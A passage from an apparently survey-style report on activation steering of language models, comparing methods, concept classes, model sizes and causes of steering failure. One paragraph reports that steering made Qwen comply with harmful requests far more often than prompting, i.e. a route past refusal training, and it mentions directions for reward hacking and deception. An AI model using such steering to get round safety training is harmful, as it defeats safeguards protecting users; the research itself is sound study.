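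None of these scores is comparable with AxBench scores, because AxBench requires the model to bring a concept into an answer about something else. The gains are also mainly on complex tasks. Averaged over the four models, CLAS raised arithmetic from 42% to 76% and avoidance of repetition from 58.5% to 93.75%. Positive sentiment scored 87.5% with CLAS and 86% with a fixed strength, while pompous vocabulary scored 77% with CLAS and 81.75% with a fixed strength. A fixed strength may therefore be good enough for moods and styles.

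A fixed steering strength isn't good enough when one answer needs two different styles. Hsu and colleagues asked models for a structured record containing an exact copy of a text and two edited versions, and tried to make one version negative and the other positive using the same direction. CLAS did this while copying the text almost perfectly. No fixed strength could, because a fixed strength has only one sign and pushes the whole record toward the same sentiment.

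In the tests by Hsu and colleagues, directions from logistic regression, the type of probe used in AxBench, steered about as well as difference in means. With a fixed strength, they averaged 66.3% over all 11 tasks on Qwen and 76.3% on Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 69.0% and 74.6% for difference in means. Hsu and colleagues use the last token of each prompt and steer every layer, while AxBench uses every token and steers one layer. Either difference might explain why the probe did better than in AxBench, as might the easier tasks. The probe's poor steering in AxBench therefore doesn't prove that probes steer badly in general.

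### Directions that steer but don't detect

Directions can also be better at steering than at detection. LoRA and ReFT can each be restricted to learning a single direction, and Hsu and colleagues tested whether these directions detect the concept. They projected the last activation of each prompt onto a direction and trained a simple classifier on the resulting number. On Qwen, accuracy averaged over layers and tasks was 96% for RFM directions, 71% for LoRA, 69% for ReFT and 66% for random directions.

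Even a random direction averaged 92% accuracy at its best layer. The concepts in these tasks are evidently so easy to tell apart that almost any measurement of the activation contains some information about them. High accuracy at one selected layer is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents a concept.

Random directions can also steer a model if the steering strength adapts. On Qwen, CLAS with a random direction at each layer averaged 72.4% over the 11 tasks, compared with 65.1% for the real RFM directions at a fixed strength and 32.0% for random directions at a fixed strength. On the three Llama models, CLAS with random directions scored below the real directions at a fixed strength but far above random directions at a fixed strength.

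A trained strength can therefore produce much of the effect that one would credit to the direction. Real directions still do better on average (86.5% with CLAS on Qwen), so they contribute something. But a high steering score under CLAS isn't enough by itself to show that w stands for the concept, and Hsu and colleagues rely on the detection results for that claim.

### An agent that builds directions

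In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (July 2026) use an agent, a language model that can call tools, to build directions. Their system, HARP, has a database of 26 million activations with the text around each one, and tools for averaging and subtracting vectors. HARP searches the database for some tasks, but uses a simpler procedure to detect a named concept. The agent writes 25 sentences in closely matched pairs, with and without the concept, and takes the difference in means. A passage's score is the highest score of any of its tokens.

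Balasubramanian and Feizi tested this on ten AxBench concepts at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. One of their baselines was an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations.

| Method | AUROC, all negatives | AUROC, hard negatives only |
|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.892 | 0.856 |
| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 |
| SAE feature | 0.704 | 0.693 |

HARP's score drops only slightly when only hard negatives remain, probably because its matched sentences differ in little besides the concept. Ordinary difference in means averages 0.942 over the full AxBench lists, so HARP has not improved on the simple method it resembles. However, HARP needs fewer examples, 25 sentences compared with 144 texts.

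For steering, HARP scored 0.20 and the SAE 0.02, on a scale with a maximum of 2. Balasubramanian and Feizi call this a tenfold improvement, but the absolute gain is small, and HARP's score is no higher than AxBench's 0.239 for difference in means. They used GPT-5 mini as the judge, where AxBench used GPT-4o mini, and reported the best score found for each concept. They didn't test prompting or LoRA. The test shares its concepts, model and layer with AxBench, but its scores should not be ranked with AxBench's because it used a different judge and only ten concepts. A stricter judge might well explain why the SAE scored so far below its AxBench average of 0.165.

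### One adapter for every concept

MetaSteer, which Jafari and colleagues published in September 2026, trains an adapter instead of using concept directions. The adapter consists of small additions to the four weight matrices that each attention operation uses. It learns from pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without, pooled from thousands of concepts. The same adapter serves every concept, so the input has to specify which one to express. This makes MetaSteer closer to a model with extra training in following prompts about concepts than to a steering vector.

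Jafari and colleagues tested it on held-out AxBench concepts, with about 32,000 test examples, and ran the AxBench prompting method again on the same models:

| Model | Prompting | MetaSteer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 1.62 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.05 | 1.51 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.24 | 1.52 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.32 | 1.55 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.35 | 1.57 | 0.22 |
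| Qwen3 4B | 1.53 | 1.59 | 0.06 |

These scores are not directly comparable with the much lower ones in AxBench, where prompting averaged 0.894, because the two papers combine the three marks differently. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's marks and then averages across answers. Jafari and colleagues average each mark across answers first and then take the harmonic mean of the three averages. Suppose one answer gets 2, 2 and 2 and another gets 0, 2 and 2. AxBench's method scores them 2 and 0, for an average of 1. Jafari and colleagues' method gives average marks of 1, 2 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.5. Their method never gives a lower figure than AxBench's, and it obscures answers that get 0 on one mark.

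Within the table, the comparison is fair because both columns follow the same rule, and MetaSteer scores higher than prompting on all six models. Its lead shrinks steadily as prompting gets better, from 0.65 on the model where prompting is weakest to 0.06 where it is strongest. On Gemma 2 9B, MetaSteer scores higher than prompting on concept (1.42 against 1.03) and fluency (1.58 against 1.12), but lower on following the instruction (1.58 against 1.80).

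Jafari and colleagues also compared the changes that MetaSteer makes to the activations with difference-in-means directions for 150 concepts. The two agreed best for changes that affect a whole answer, such as its language or format, and less for concepts such as the way an argument develops. This fits the pattern in CLAS, where a fixed vector was enough for style but not for complex tasks. However, poor agreement with the difference-in-means direction doesn't rule out some other single direction that would work.

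### Where prompting still leads

No method that adds a single vector has outperformed prompting on the full AxBench concept lists. RePS came closer than earlier methods but still did worse than prompting, as did SAE features, even on concepts selected to suit them. MetaSteer outperformed prompting, but only by training the model on thousands of other concepts.

Prompting also does well in the CLAS tests, although the main comparison omits it. The single-task results include a version in which the prompt just states the task. On Qwen, this version averages 86.8% over the ten tasks in the table above, against 86.3% for CLAS. Prompting is well ahead on translation (96% to 77%) and on writing summaries in a personal style (80% to 70%). On Llama 3.2 1B, CLAS leads 58.3% to 55.9%, largely because such a small model often fails to follow the prompt.

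Scores for personality traits have almost no room to improve. Jafari and colleagues compared MetaSteer with a prompting method on a benchmark of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Both methods scored between 4.92 and 4.98 out of 5 on all six models, and each scored higher than the other on three of them.

Prompting works poorly when the request conflicts with the model's training. Qwen complied with harmful requests in 13% of cases when the prompt told it to, compared with 88% with CLAS and 76% with steering at a fixed strength. Users can also easily override a prompt that forbids a concept by writing another prompt. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that suppression with RePS withstood such attacks, while instructions in the prompt often failed.

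Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting will be hard to match in practice because developers train models to respond to prompts, and they describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model. The scores so far support their view. Prompting's score rose far more than LoReFT's from the 2B to the 9B version of Gemma 2, and MetaSteer's lead was smallest where prompting was strongest. But the largest model in these comparisons has 70 billion parameters, so they don't test whether prompting's advantage keeps growing in the strongest current models.

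## Success rates by kind of concept and by model

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, published by Beaglehole and colleagues in *Science* in February 2026, gives the most detailed success rates by kind of concept, using the benchmark of 512 fears, places, personas, experts and moods. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the method needed fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on one graphics processor to find a concept and steer towards it. It also worked in languages such as Chinese and Hindi. The researchers "observed that newer and larger LLMs were more steerable", but they could not test closed models such as Claude.

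Davarmanesh and colleagues ran the same benchmark with several extraction procedures and found that a class of concepts can look easy or hard depending on the procedure.

### Token choice and soft labels

The table gives the percentage of concept-question pairs that passed on Llama 3.1 8B, with directions from recursive feature machines (RFMs). The first four numeric columns each use one fixed token from the header of the assistant's turn. The last two use a token selected by attention, the first with binary labels and the second with soft labels.

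| Class | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Line break | By attention | By attention, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 12.1 | 72.7 | 91.5 |
| Places | 76.7 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 77.9 | 95.6 |
| Personas | 46.4 | 24.7 | 62.5 | 33.4 | 62.7 | 93.6 |
| Experts | 36.3 | 13.5 | 54.7 | 33.9 | 78.6 | 96.5 |
| Moods | 72.5 | 78.8 | 99.0 | 96.9 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
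| Average | 61.3 | 26.6 | 49.3 | 39.9 | 78.2 | 94.8 |

The gap between the easiest and hardest classes is 89 points with the closing marker, which the *Science* paper used, and 5 points with soft labels. This means that most of the difference between classes on this model came from how well the extraction suited them, and that fears were not inherently hard to steer towards.

Choosing the token by attention helps some classes much more than others. For experts it beats the best fixed token by 24 points, so the best token probably differs between layers. For fears it does slightly worse than using the opening marker at every layer. Soft labels then add 31 points for personas, a class that includes Aristotle, Elon Musk and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The rate for moods, which was already near the maximum, falls by two points.

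The extraction algorithm also affects some classes more than others. Davarmanesh and colleagues compared five algorithms, all with binary labels and the token chosen by attention:

| Class | RFM | Difference in means | PCA on differences | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 72.7 | 75.6 | 75.0 | 62.4 | 34.1 |
| Places | 77.9 | 77.3 | 80.6 | 60.4 | 31.0 |
| Personas | 62.7 | 60.2 | 59.0 | 55.9 | 39.6 |
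| Experts | 78.6 | 61.0 | 56.9 | 71.8 | 52.7 |
| Moods | 99.0 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 96.5 |
| Average | 78.2 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 69.7 | 50.8 |

All five algorithms work for moods. Difference in means does about as well as the RFM on every class except experts, where it is 18 points behind. Soft labels raise linear regression from 50.8% to 83.5%, above the RFM's rate with binary labels. The choice of labels can therefore matter more than the choice of algorithm.

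### How much would pass anyway?

Davarmanesh and colleagues report no score for random directions, so their rates don't show how often an answer would pass without a direction for the concept. The lowest rates provide a rough substitute, as they did for places. Across the five algorithms and four fixed tokens, the lowest rate was 4.6% for fears, 8.4% for experts and 12.4% for personas, so a lenient judge or a lucky answer can hardly explain a high rate in these classes.

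For moods, by contrast, about half of the pairs passed even in the worst case. Even a poor direction may contain much of the mood, or the test may be easy to pass. Its questions include "How are you feeling today?", which prompts the model to express some mood, and the judge may accept a similar mood instead of the intended one. The 99% pass rate is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that moods are the easiest class.

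In some of the printed failures, the model produced a concept of the right class but not the intended one. When the researchers steered it towards a behavioural economist with a direction from the line break, it introduced itself as a cognitive psychologist. When they steered it towards a number theorist, the direction from the word "assistant" produced a question about black holes, while the direction from the token chosen by attention produced one about the Riemann zeta function. In these cases the weaker direction seems to have captured academic work in general but not the particular field. There are too few examples to tell how common this is.

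### From passed questions to steered concepts

The rise from 49.3% to 94.8% nearly doubles the number of questions passed, but the number of fully steered concepts could have risen by more or less than that. Each concept gets five questions, so a concept that fails at least one of them scores at most 0.8. If x is the share of concepts that pass all five, then

average score ≤ x + 0.8 × (1 − x)

If the five classes are equal in size, an average of 94.8% means that between 74% and 94.8% of the concepts pass every question. The share can't be higher, because those concepts alone would then push the average above 94.8%. By the same reasoning, the original average of 49.3% allows a share from 0% to 49.3%. The number of fully steered concepts therefore rose by at least half, and possibly by far more.

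Even a concept that passes all five questions may have needed a different steering strength for each, because the benchmark counts only the best of several tries.

### Two larger Llama models

Soft labels had opposite effects on two models with 70 billion parameters:

| Class | Llama 3.1 70B, binary | Llama 3.1 70B, soft | Llama 3.3 70B, binary | Llama 3.3 70B, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 56.6 | 51.7 | 60.6 | 70.5 |
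| Places | 88.8 | 81.7 | 89.4 | 93.7 |
| Personas | 90.1 | 76.3 | 79.0 | 87.6 |
| Experts | 87.5 | 70.0 | 63.5 | 71.2 |
| Moods | 91.8 | 82.9 | 81.2 | 92.2 |
| Average | 83.0 | 72.5 | 74.7 | 83.0 |

Davarmanesh and colleagues include Llama 3.3 70B, where soft labels help, in their main comparison. They report Llama 3.1 70B, where soft labels lower success rates for every class of concept, only in the supplementary tables. Their claim that the method nearly doubles the number of steered concepts fits the 8B model, but on the larger models soft labels raise or lower success rates by around ten points.

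The steering strengths differed between binary and soft labels on these models. On Llama 3.3 70B, binary labels had six strengths from 0.40 to 0.45, and soft labels had eight from 0.44 to 0.58. Stronger steering may explain some of the gain from soft labels on that model. On Llama 3.1 70B, soft labels did worse despite having ten strengths over a wider range, so testing too few strengths can't be the reason.

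More training data removed the disadvantage of soft labels. With 1,200 prompts per concept instead of 400, soft labels averaged 84.3% on Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 83.4% for binary labels. On Llama 3.3 70B, they averaged 85.9%, compared with 72.1%. Davarmanesh and colleagues conclude that extra data helps soft labels and hurts binary ones, but it hurt binary labels only on Llama 3.3. They also mention rescaling the activations and the soft labels for this experiment. If they did so only for the larger dataset, rescaling may account for part of the improvement.

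Fears are the hardest class in all four columns of the table. With three times as much data, they remain the hardest except with soft labels on Llama 3.3, where experts have a slightly lower success rate. The rank of personas varies much more: with binary labels, they are the hardest class on the 8B model but the second easiest on Llama 3.1 70B. A ranking of concept classes from one model may therefore not hold for another, even within the Llama family.

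The best layers to steer also differ between models. Davarmanesh and colleagues tested this on 25 concepts, five from each class. Llama 3.1 8B did best when they steered all the layers. Llama 3.3 70B did best with about 70 of its 80 layers, but steering roughly half of them worked about as well. In the 8B model, the layers where attention to the prefix was significant varied more between individual experts and personas than between fears, places or moods. This may partly explain why experts gain so much from choosing the token separately at each layer.

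### Qwen

Davarmanesh and colleagues also present results on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B and 32B as evidence that soft labels work outside the Llama family. They tested both kinds of label at the same eight steering strengths on the 14B model, so that comparison is fairer than the one on Llama 3.3.

Some of their sample answers are clear failures, however. When they steered Qwen2.5 14B towards a love of Bogotá, using soft labels, and asked for its favourite place, it named Hangzhou, the Chinese city where Qwen's developer, Alibaba, is based. It gave the same answer when they steered it towards Cairo. The direction may have strengthened the idea of loving a place without supplying the right place, much as the weak directions on Llama produced the wrong kind of academic. Steering the same model towards an algebraist worked much better, producing an answer about "infinite dimensions" and algebraic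 structures.

### Are larger models easier to steer?

Newer and larger models are not consistently easier to steer on the 512 concepts. With binary labels, the average success rate is 78.2% on Llama 3.1 8B, 83.0% on Llama 3.1 70B and 74.7% on the newer Llama 3.3 70B. With soft labels and the original amount of data, the 8B model has a much higher average than both 70B models.

The *Science* paper may still have described its own results correctly. It used the closing marker, which on Llama 3.1 8B is the best fixed token for personas, experts and moods but a poor one for fears and places. If that token works better for fears and places on larger models, those models would look more steerable, and the gap between them and smaller models would shrink once each class had a suitable token. Testing this explanation would require success rates for every token on the larger models too.

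Other comparisons suggest that size helps among very small models but makes little difference beyond a few billion parameters. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* examined Pythia, a family of models that differ mainly in size. The number of concept families classed as steerable rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, and the average effect of steering on the target token's probability rose about 3.4-fold. Both levelled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion.

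A family counts as "steerable" if a measure designed to predict steering exceeds 0.1, whether or not steering itself passes a test. The measure still tracks the actual effect of steering closely, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across the models tested, and the average effect follows the same pattern as the number of steerable families.

The fixed-strength results of Hsu and colleagues look similar. The average rose by 22 points from the 1B Llama model to the 8B one, but by less than a point from 8B to 70B. In AxBench, difference in means did no better on the 9B Gemma model than on the 2B one, though each model was tested on its own lists of concepts.

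*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), an audit of claimed parallels between language models and neuroscience, looked for a trend within one family. It found none that it could detect in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. It then tested five larger models and estimated the effect of steering in each, with a 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data:

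| Model | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 5.5 | 4.5 to 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.9 | 18.5 to 27.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.9 | 2.7 to 7.2 |
| Llama 70B | 4.5 | 3.0 to 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.1 | 6.0 to 8.3 |

Every interval is above zero, so steering still has an effect at these sizes. The effects don't rise steadily with size, but the models come from different families, so the audit draws no conclusion about a trend. The audit also compared number formats, since researchers often store large models in 8-bit numbers to save memory. On Qwen3 32B, the effect was 4.3 in 8-bit format and 4.9 in the usual 16-bit format, with overlapping intervals.

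The audit relies on average effects because success rates depend on how finely researchers search for the right steering strength. Its success rate on Qwen3 32B was 0.38, but that search used widely spaced strengths. The search on the 14B model was finer, so comparing the two success rates could make the larger model look harder to steer than it is. To compare models of different sizes by success rate, researchers need to run the same search on each one, adjusted for the length of that model's activations.

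None of these results covers the strongest closed models, and the largest model tested here has 72 billion parameters.

### A thousand pairs of opposites

Most concepts that matter for AI safety fall outside the five classes. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) chose 1,036 such concepts, each with an opposite, in 148 classes that include honesty and deception, moral foundations and styles of planning. A person supplies only one sentence of guidance for each pair. The guidance for "genuine goal pursuit" and "reward hacking" describes one agent that works towards the intended objective and another that exploits the scoring system.

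A language model then invents a setting and writes two stories in it, one for each side, keeping everything else the same. Two models wrote 2,000 stories per pair in five languages and ten genres, for about $500 in total. The direction is the difference in means between the two sides, with each story averaged over all its tokens after the first 50.

Averaging over so many tokens seems to make the extraction less fragile. Scherbakov and colleagues presented the same stories to Qwen3 8B in five formats, some as plain text and some as an assistant's answer, and got nearly the same directions, with average cosines mostly between 0.92 and 0.97. On the 512 concepts, by contrast, moving to a neighbouring token could change a class's success rate by more than 60 points. However, the first test measured how similar the directions were and the second measured how well they steered, and similar directions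 can still differ in how well they steer.

To test steering, Scherbakov and colleagues wrote 24 prompts for each of 1,035 pairs. A prompt raises the theme of the pair but favours neither side. At each layer tested, they added

α × (average length of the layer's activations) × (w / length of w)

for one side, and subtracted it for the other. An α of 0.5 therefore always means a step half as long as a typical activation, which makes strengths comparable between models. Using AxBench's three marks and their harmonic mean, the best average scores were 1.27 out of 2 for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.24 for Qwen3 8B and 1.18 for Gemma 2 9B. At this size, then, the choice of model family made little difference.

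These scores are about five times the AxBench average for difference in means. Each model's score uses one layer and one strength for all pairs, rather than settings tuned for each concept. Each score is an average over almost 50,000 answers, so choosing the best setting can hardly have inflated it.

The prompts explain at least part of the gap. AxBench often asks a model to bring a concept into an unrelated answer, but these prompts are already about the right theme, so an unsteered model could do well on them. If it always fully expressed the same side, it would score 2 for that side and 0 for the other, an average of 1. If it gave a balanced answer that earned 1 for the presence of each side and full marks for relevance and fluency, it would score 1.5 for each side.

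In one published example, Llama 3.1 8B answers a question about whether people can change their socioeconomic circumstances. Its unsteered answer credits hard work and determination, and steering towards "hardiness" produces almost the same text. Steering towards "helplessness" gives a clearly different answer, in which people are stuck where they were born. To measure the effect of steering, one has to subtract the score of unsteered answers to the same prompts from the average of 1.27. The average alone doesn't establish Scherbakov and colleagues' claim that steering works on "almost every" pair.

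To test detection, they searched 128,000 chat exchanges and the same number of web texts for passages that scored high on each direction, and a judge model checked the best candidates. In each model family, they found at least one real example for every direction, and at least 64 for between 920 and 953 of the 1,036. Broad contrasts of style, such as formal and casual, produced the most examples, while specialised code and attacks on a model's safety produced the fewest. Passages of the last two kinds are probably rarer in ordinary text, so the low counts don't necessarily mean that their directions are worse.

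### Broad aims and exact wording

Concepts that require particular wording or punctuation are consistently hard to steer. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* tested 150 concepts with 50 prompts each on Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Low-level concepts, such as using emojis or a style of punctuation, had much lower success rates than the others. Mid-level concepts had slightly higher success rates than the most abstract ones.

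SteerEval uses different concepts and a different scoring rule, but its results show a similar pattern. The difference-in-means method scores about 2.9 out of 4 on the two broader levels and less than 0.1 on exact wording. Judge error is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

Scoring may exaggerate the gap between broad concepts and exact wording. An answer either contains "hooray" or doesn't, while a judge can give partial credit for enthusiasm. Broad concepts also score higher before steering, because the unsteered model already expresses some of them, so the gain from steering differs less between the levels than the final scores do. But a method that scores below 0.1 on exact wording has achieved almost nothing at that level, whether measured by final score or by gain.

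The strength setting can also distort a comparison between kinds of concept. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, the success rate rises with strength and then falls once the steering is too strong, and the useful range varies by concept. Suppose that moods work best at strength 0.6 and fears at 0.9. Testing both at 0.6 would underestimate the success rate for fears. Comparing each kind at its own best strength, chosen on prompts not used in the test, avoids this problem.

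### Where the studies agree

Moods and emotions do well under quite different tests. They pass most questions on all three Llama models, and human readers in the study by Diallo and colleagues noticed the effect of steering for five of six emotions. Personality traits, such as nervousness in *PERSONA*, also respond well in the few tests that include them. Both groups have exceptions, such as surprise among the emotions.

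The evidence conflicts most for concepts with specific content, such as a particular fear, place or academic field. On Llama 3.1 8B, success rates for these concepts range from about 5% to 97% depending on the extraction procedure. Difference in means passes 61% to 77% of the questions about fears, places and experts when the token is chosen using attention, but it scores poorly in AxBench, where many concepts are also specific subjects. The difference could come from the extraction, the model or the test. The test for the 512 concepts uses questions that make it natural to mention the concept, requires only a yes from the judge, and counts only the best result from several steering strengths.

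Researchers could separate these explanations by testing one set of directions on both kinds of prompt and scoring the same answers by both rules. If specific concepts failed only on unrelated prompts, the directions would be strong enough to determine which fear or place an answer mentions, but too weak to introduce one when the prompt is unrelated.

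## Why steering fails for some concepts and prompts

A low steering score can have at least three causes. The extraction may not produce a usable direction. The direction may move the model's output towards the concept on most prompts but away from it on others. Or the unsteered model may already express the concept, which leaves little for the direction to add. Each cause needs a different remedy, and an average score doesn't show which cause is responsible.

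Suppose researchers steer a model towards two concepts and measure, on ten prompts each, how far the model moves towards the concept. For the first concept, every prompt moves by +1. For the second, five prompts move by +3 and five by −1. The averages are

(10 × 1) / 10 = 1

(5 × 3 + 5 × (−1)) / 10 = 1

The two directions look equally good, but the second one works backwards on half of the prompts.

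### Prompts that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan and colleagues measured such reversals in 2024. They used 40 sets of two-choice questions and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, with difference in means at one layer of each. They measured the effect of steering through logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before it turns them into probabilities:

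d = logit of the answer that matches the behaviour − logit of the other answer

They computed d at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is the steerability. A slope of 2 means that d rises by 2 for each unit of strength, and a negative slope means that steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

For every behaviour, the slope varied widely from question to question and was negative for some. In several datasets, it was negative for almost half of the questions. The slopes for questions about corrigibility clustered around a single high value, while those for questions about preferring a small reward now to a larger one later formed two clusters.

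Token sampling can't cause these reversals, because d depends only on the model's scores, not on which token is drawn. But a reversal doesn't always change the answer. If the model has to choose between the two answers, the probability of the matching one is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). A fall in d from 8 to 7 leaves this probability above 99.9%, whereas a fall from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers it from 62% to 38%. The share of reversed questions can therefore be much larger than the share on which steering produces the wrong answer.

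Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues assigned the answer letters at random, so A and B matched the behaviour equally often. Even so, corrigibility was easier to steer when the matching answer was B, and an AI's awareness of its own nature was easier to steer when the matching answer was A. In the example above, the second concept would show this pattern if all five prompts that moved by +3 had B as the matching answer. Balancing the letters in the training examples evidently doesn't remove the bias. Even with this bias taken into account, much of the variation in many datasets remained unexplained.

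The same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer on both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, not the model. But both models answered the same questions in the same format, and the researchers read the activations at the same kind of token, so a flaw in the questions or the extraction would also produce this correlation.

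The researchers also tested whether directions computed from ordinary prompts still worked when the prompt included instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steering mostly still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well before, with rank correlations of 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen, but the average effect was smaller. Directions transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with both kinds of prompt. This is a problem for steering, because people mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't already show.

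### Two predictors from the training examples

Steering barely changed some behaviours. Tan and colleagues suggested that the datasets were too small or too poor, that the label covered several separate behaviours, or that no single direction represented the behaviour. Braun then looked for warning signs in the training examples, which researchers can check before steering. He used 36 of these datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat, computing each direction from 250 pairs of examples and testing it on 500 other questions.

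One predictor is directional agreement. For each pair, subtracting the activation with the other answer from the one with the matching answer gives a difference δᵢ. The concept direction w is the average of these differences, and the agreement is their average cosine with it:

agreement = average of (δᵢ · w) / (|δᵢ| × |w|)

The differences (2,0) and (4,−2) average to (3,−1), and their cosines with that average are 0.95 and 0.99. The differences (3,4) and (3,−6) have the same average, but their cosines with it are only 0.32 and 0.71. The average direction therefore represents the first pair much better than the second.

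The other predictor is the separation of the two classes along the direction. Every activation gets a score h · w, and the discriminability index compares the gap between the class averages with the spread within the classes:

d′ = (mean positive score − mean negative score) / √((positive variance + negative variance) / 2)

In the two-dimensional example from the start of the report, the positive examples score 8 and 14 and the negative ones 2 and 0. The means are 11 and 1, and the variances are 9 and 1, so d′ is 10/√5, or about 4.5. If both variances were 100, d′ would be 1 and the classes would overlap heavily.

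Datasets with higher agreement or better separation had larger steering effects and fewer reversed questions. Braun reports statistically significant rank correlations for both predictors. With 36 datasets, however, a correlation of about 0.33 is significant at the usual 5% level, so a significant correlation can still be too weak to predict how well steering will work for a single concept. The two predictors also correlate with each other, so they aren't independent evidence.

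The length of the direction may account for part of the link between agreement and effect size. If the differences all have length 10, their average has length 10 when they point the same way, but only 5 when each lies at 60 degrees to the average. Braun mostly steers at strength 1 without rescaling the directions, so he also steers less strongly for concepts with poor agreement. Weaker steering doesn't readily explain why more questions move the wrong way, so the link between agreement and reversals is stronger evidence for his account than the link with effect size.

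More training data would probably not fix most of the failures. For most datasets, a direction computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500. Directions for easily steered behaviours needed the fewest pairs to stabilise. Changing the training prompts didn't help much either. Braun compared seven kinds, which differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction to show the behaviour, or five worked examples. The different prompts produced clearly different directions for the same behaviour, but these directions worked about equally well and tended to fail on the same datasets.

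Braun concludes that steering is unreliable where a single straight direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. His measurements fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if a dataset mixed two behaviours that each had a good direction. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by clustering the activation differences and testing whether a separate direction for each cluster reliably steers the questions in that cluster.

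### A measure based on the model's output

Both of Braun's predictors describe the training examples, and neither checks whether the later layers will turn a change along the direction into different text. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Jayadev Billa uses a measure that comes closer to this. The logit lens, an older technique, takes an activation from an earlier layer and applies the model's last step to it, as if no layers remained. The linear accessibility of a concept at a layer is then

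A = share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct answer first

For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", the lens succeeds at a given layer if "France" ranks first. The measure needs no training and only one pass through the model per prompt.

To compare concepts, Billa built prompt families of similar size and wording, each with two possible one-word answers, such as Europe or Asia. For each family, he recorded the highest A at any layer and the most that steering raised the probability of a target word. The correlation between the two was 0.86 to 0.91, partly because both were near zero in some families. When he kept only families with A above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 on Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models. Each of these figures is uncertain because it is based on only 9 to 14 families.

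An earlier comparison of families that differed in task type and number of answers found almost no relationship (0.18). The measure therefore seems good at identifying hopeless cases but less dependable for ranking the others. It also currently requires a single correct token, so it doesn't apply to concepts such as a fear of marriage or a cheerful tone.

The lens helps explain why a concept can be easy to detect at a layer where steering does nothing. A trained probe identified the target answers with more than 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. For five kinds of task, A was zero through layer 15 and rose only in the last third of the model. When Billa steered prompts about London towards Paris, the answers didn't change at layer 13, but steering at layer 22 made Gemma continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

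Steering can fail even when accessibility is high. For even and odd numbers, A reached 0.27, but steering raised the probability of "odd" by less than 0.01. Applying the model's last step to the direction itself placed "odd" below rank 13,000 among about 256,000 tokens, so the direction mainly pushed towards other words.

### Four types of failed prompt

Billa also sorted the prompts on which steering failed. He took five measurements of each failed prompt and let a clustering program group similar ones. Four types emerged, whose shares varied across the three tasks with enough data:

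| Type | Share of failures | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The activation scores below zero on the concept direction |
| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | The measurements match those of successful prompts, and the correct token ranks second to fifth |
| Chaotic | 10–27% | Small random changes to the activation alter the output a great deal |
| Low engagement | about 10% | Random changes have little effect, and the score on the direction is low |

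Billa recommends different responses for different types. For a chaotic prompt, he recommends steering a neighbouring layer, and for one that looks like a success, examining the probabilities of all the leading tokens, since the right one may be only slightly less likely than the top one. But the groups are not sharply separated. Their silhouette scores, which approach 1 for compact and distant clusters, were between 0.32 and 0.59. The range for "wrong direction" is also wide. It could account for anywhere from a third of the failures to nearly all of them.

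Billa attributes the "wrong direction" failures to the model not encoding the concept for that prompt, but the score alone doesn't support this. To steer arithmetic towards the answer 9, for example, he subtracts the average activation for sums with other answers from the average for sums that make 9, and adds the result to the activations for sums with other answers. Because the direction is the difference between these two averages, sums with other answers must score lower on it, on average, than sums that make 9. A low or negative score for "2 + 5 =" may only reflect that the sum doesn't make 9, so it doesn't show whether the model can add.

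His other results show that a linear measure can miss an answer that the model can produce. On the geography prompts that Gemma 2 2B answered correctly, the lens ranked the right answer first only 47% of the time, even at its best layer. A small neural network trained to correct the activations recovered all the geography answers, including those Gemma got wrong. Some of that success may come from what the network learned in training, but the information was clearly easier to extract than the lens results suggested.

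A poor direction could produce negative scores as well. The direction for "November" came from only ten prompts with that answer, while each activation had 2,304 numbers. Reading the wrong token can also make a concept look absent, as it did for hundreds of concepts that were later recovered on Llama 3.1 8B. A direct test would be to ask the unsteered model the same questions in several forms, then compare the share of "wrong direction" failures between the questions it can answer and those it can't. If the model knows most of the answers, missing knowledge can't be the main cause.

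### Traits the model already shows

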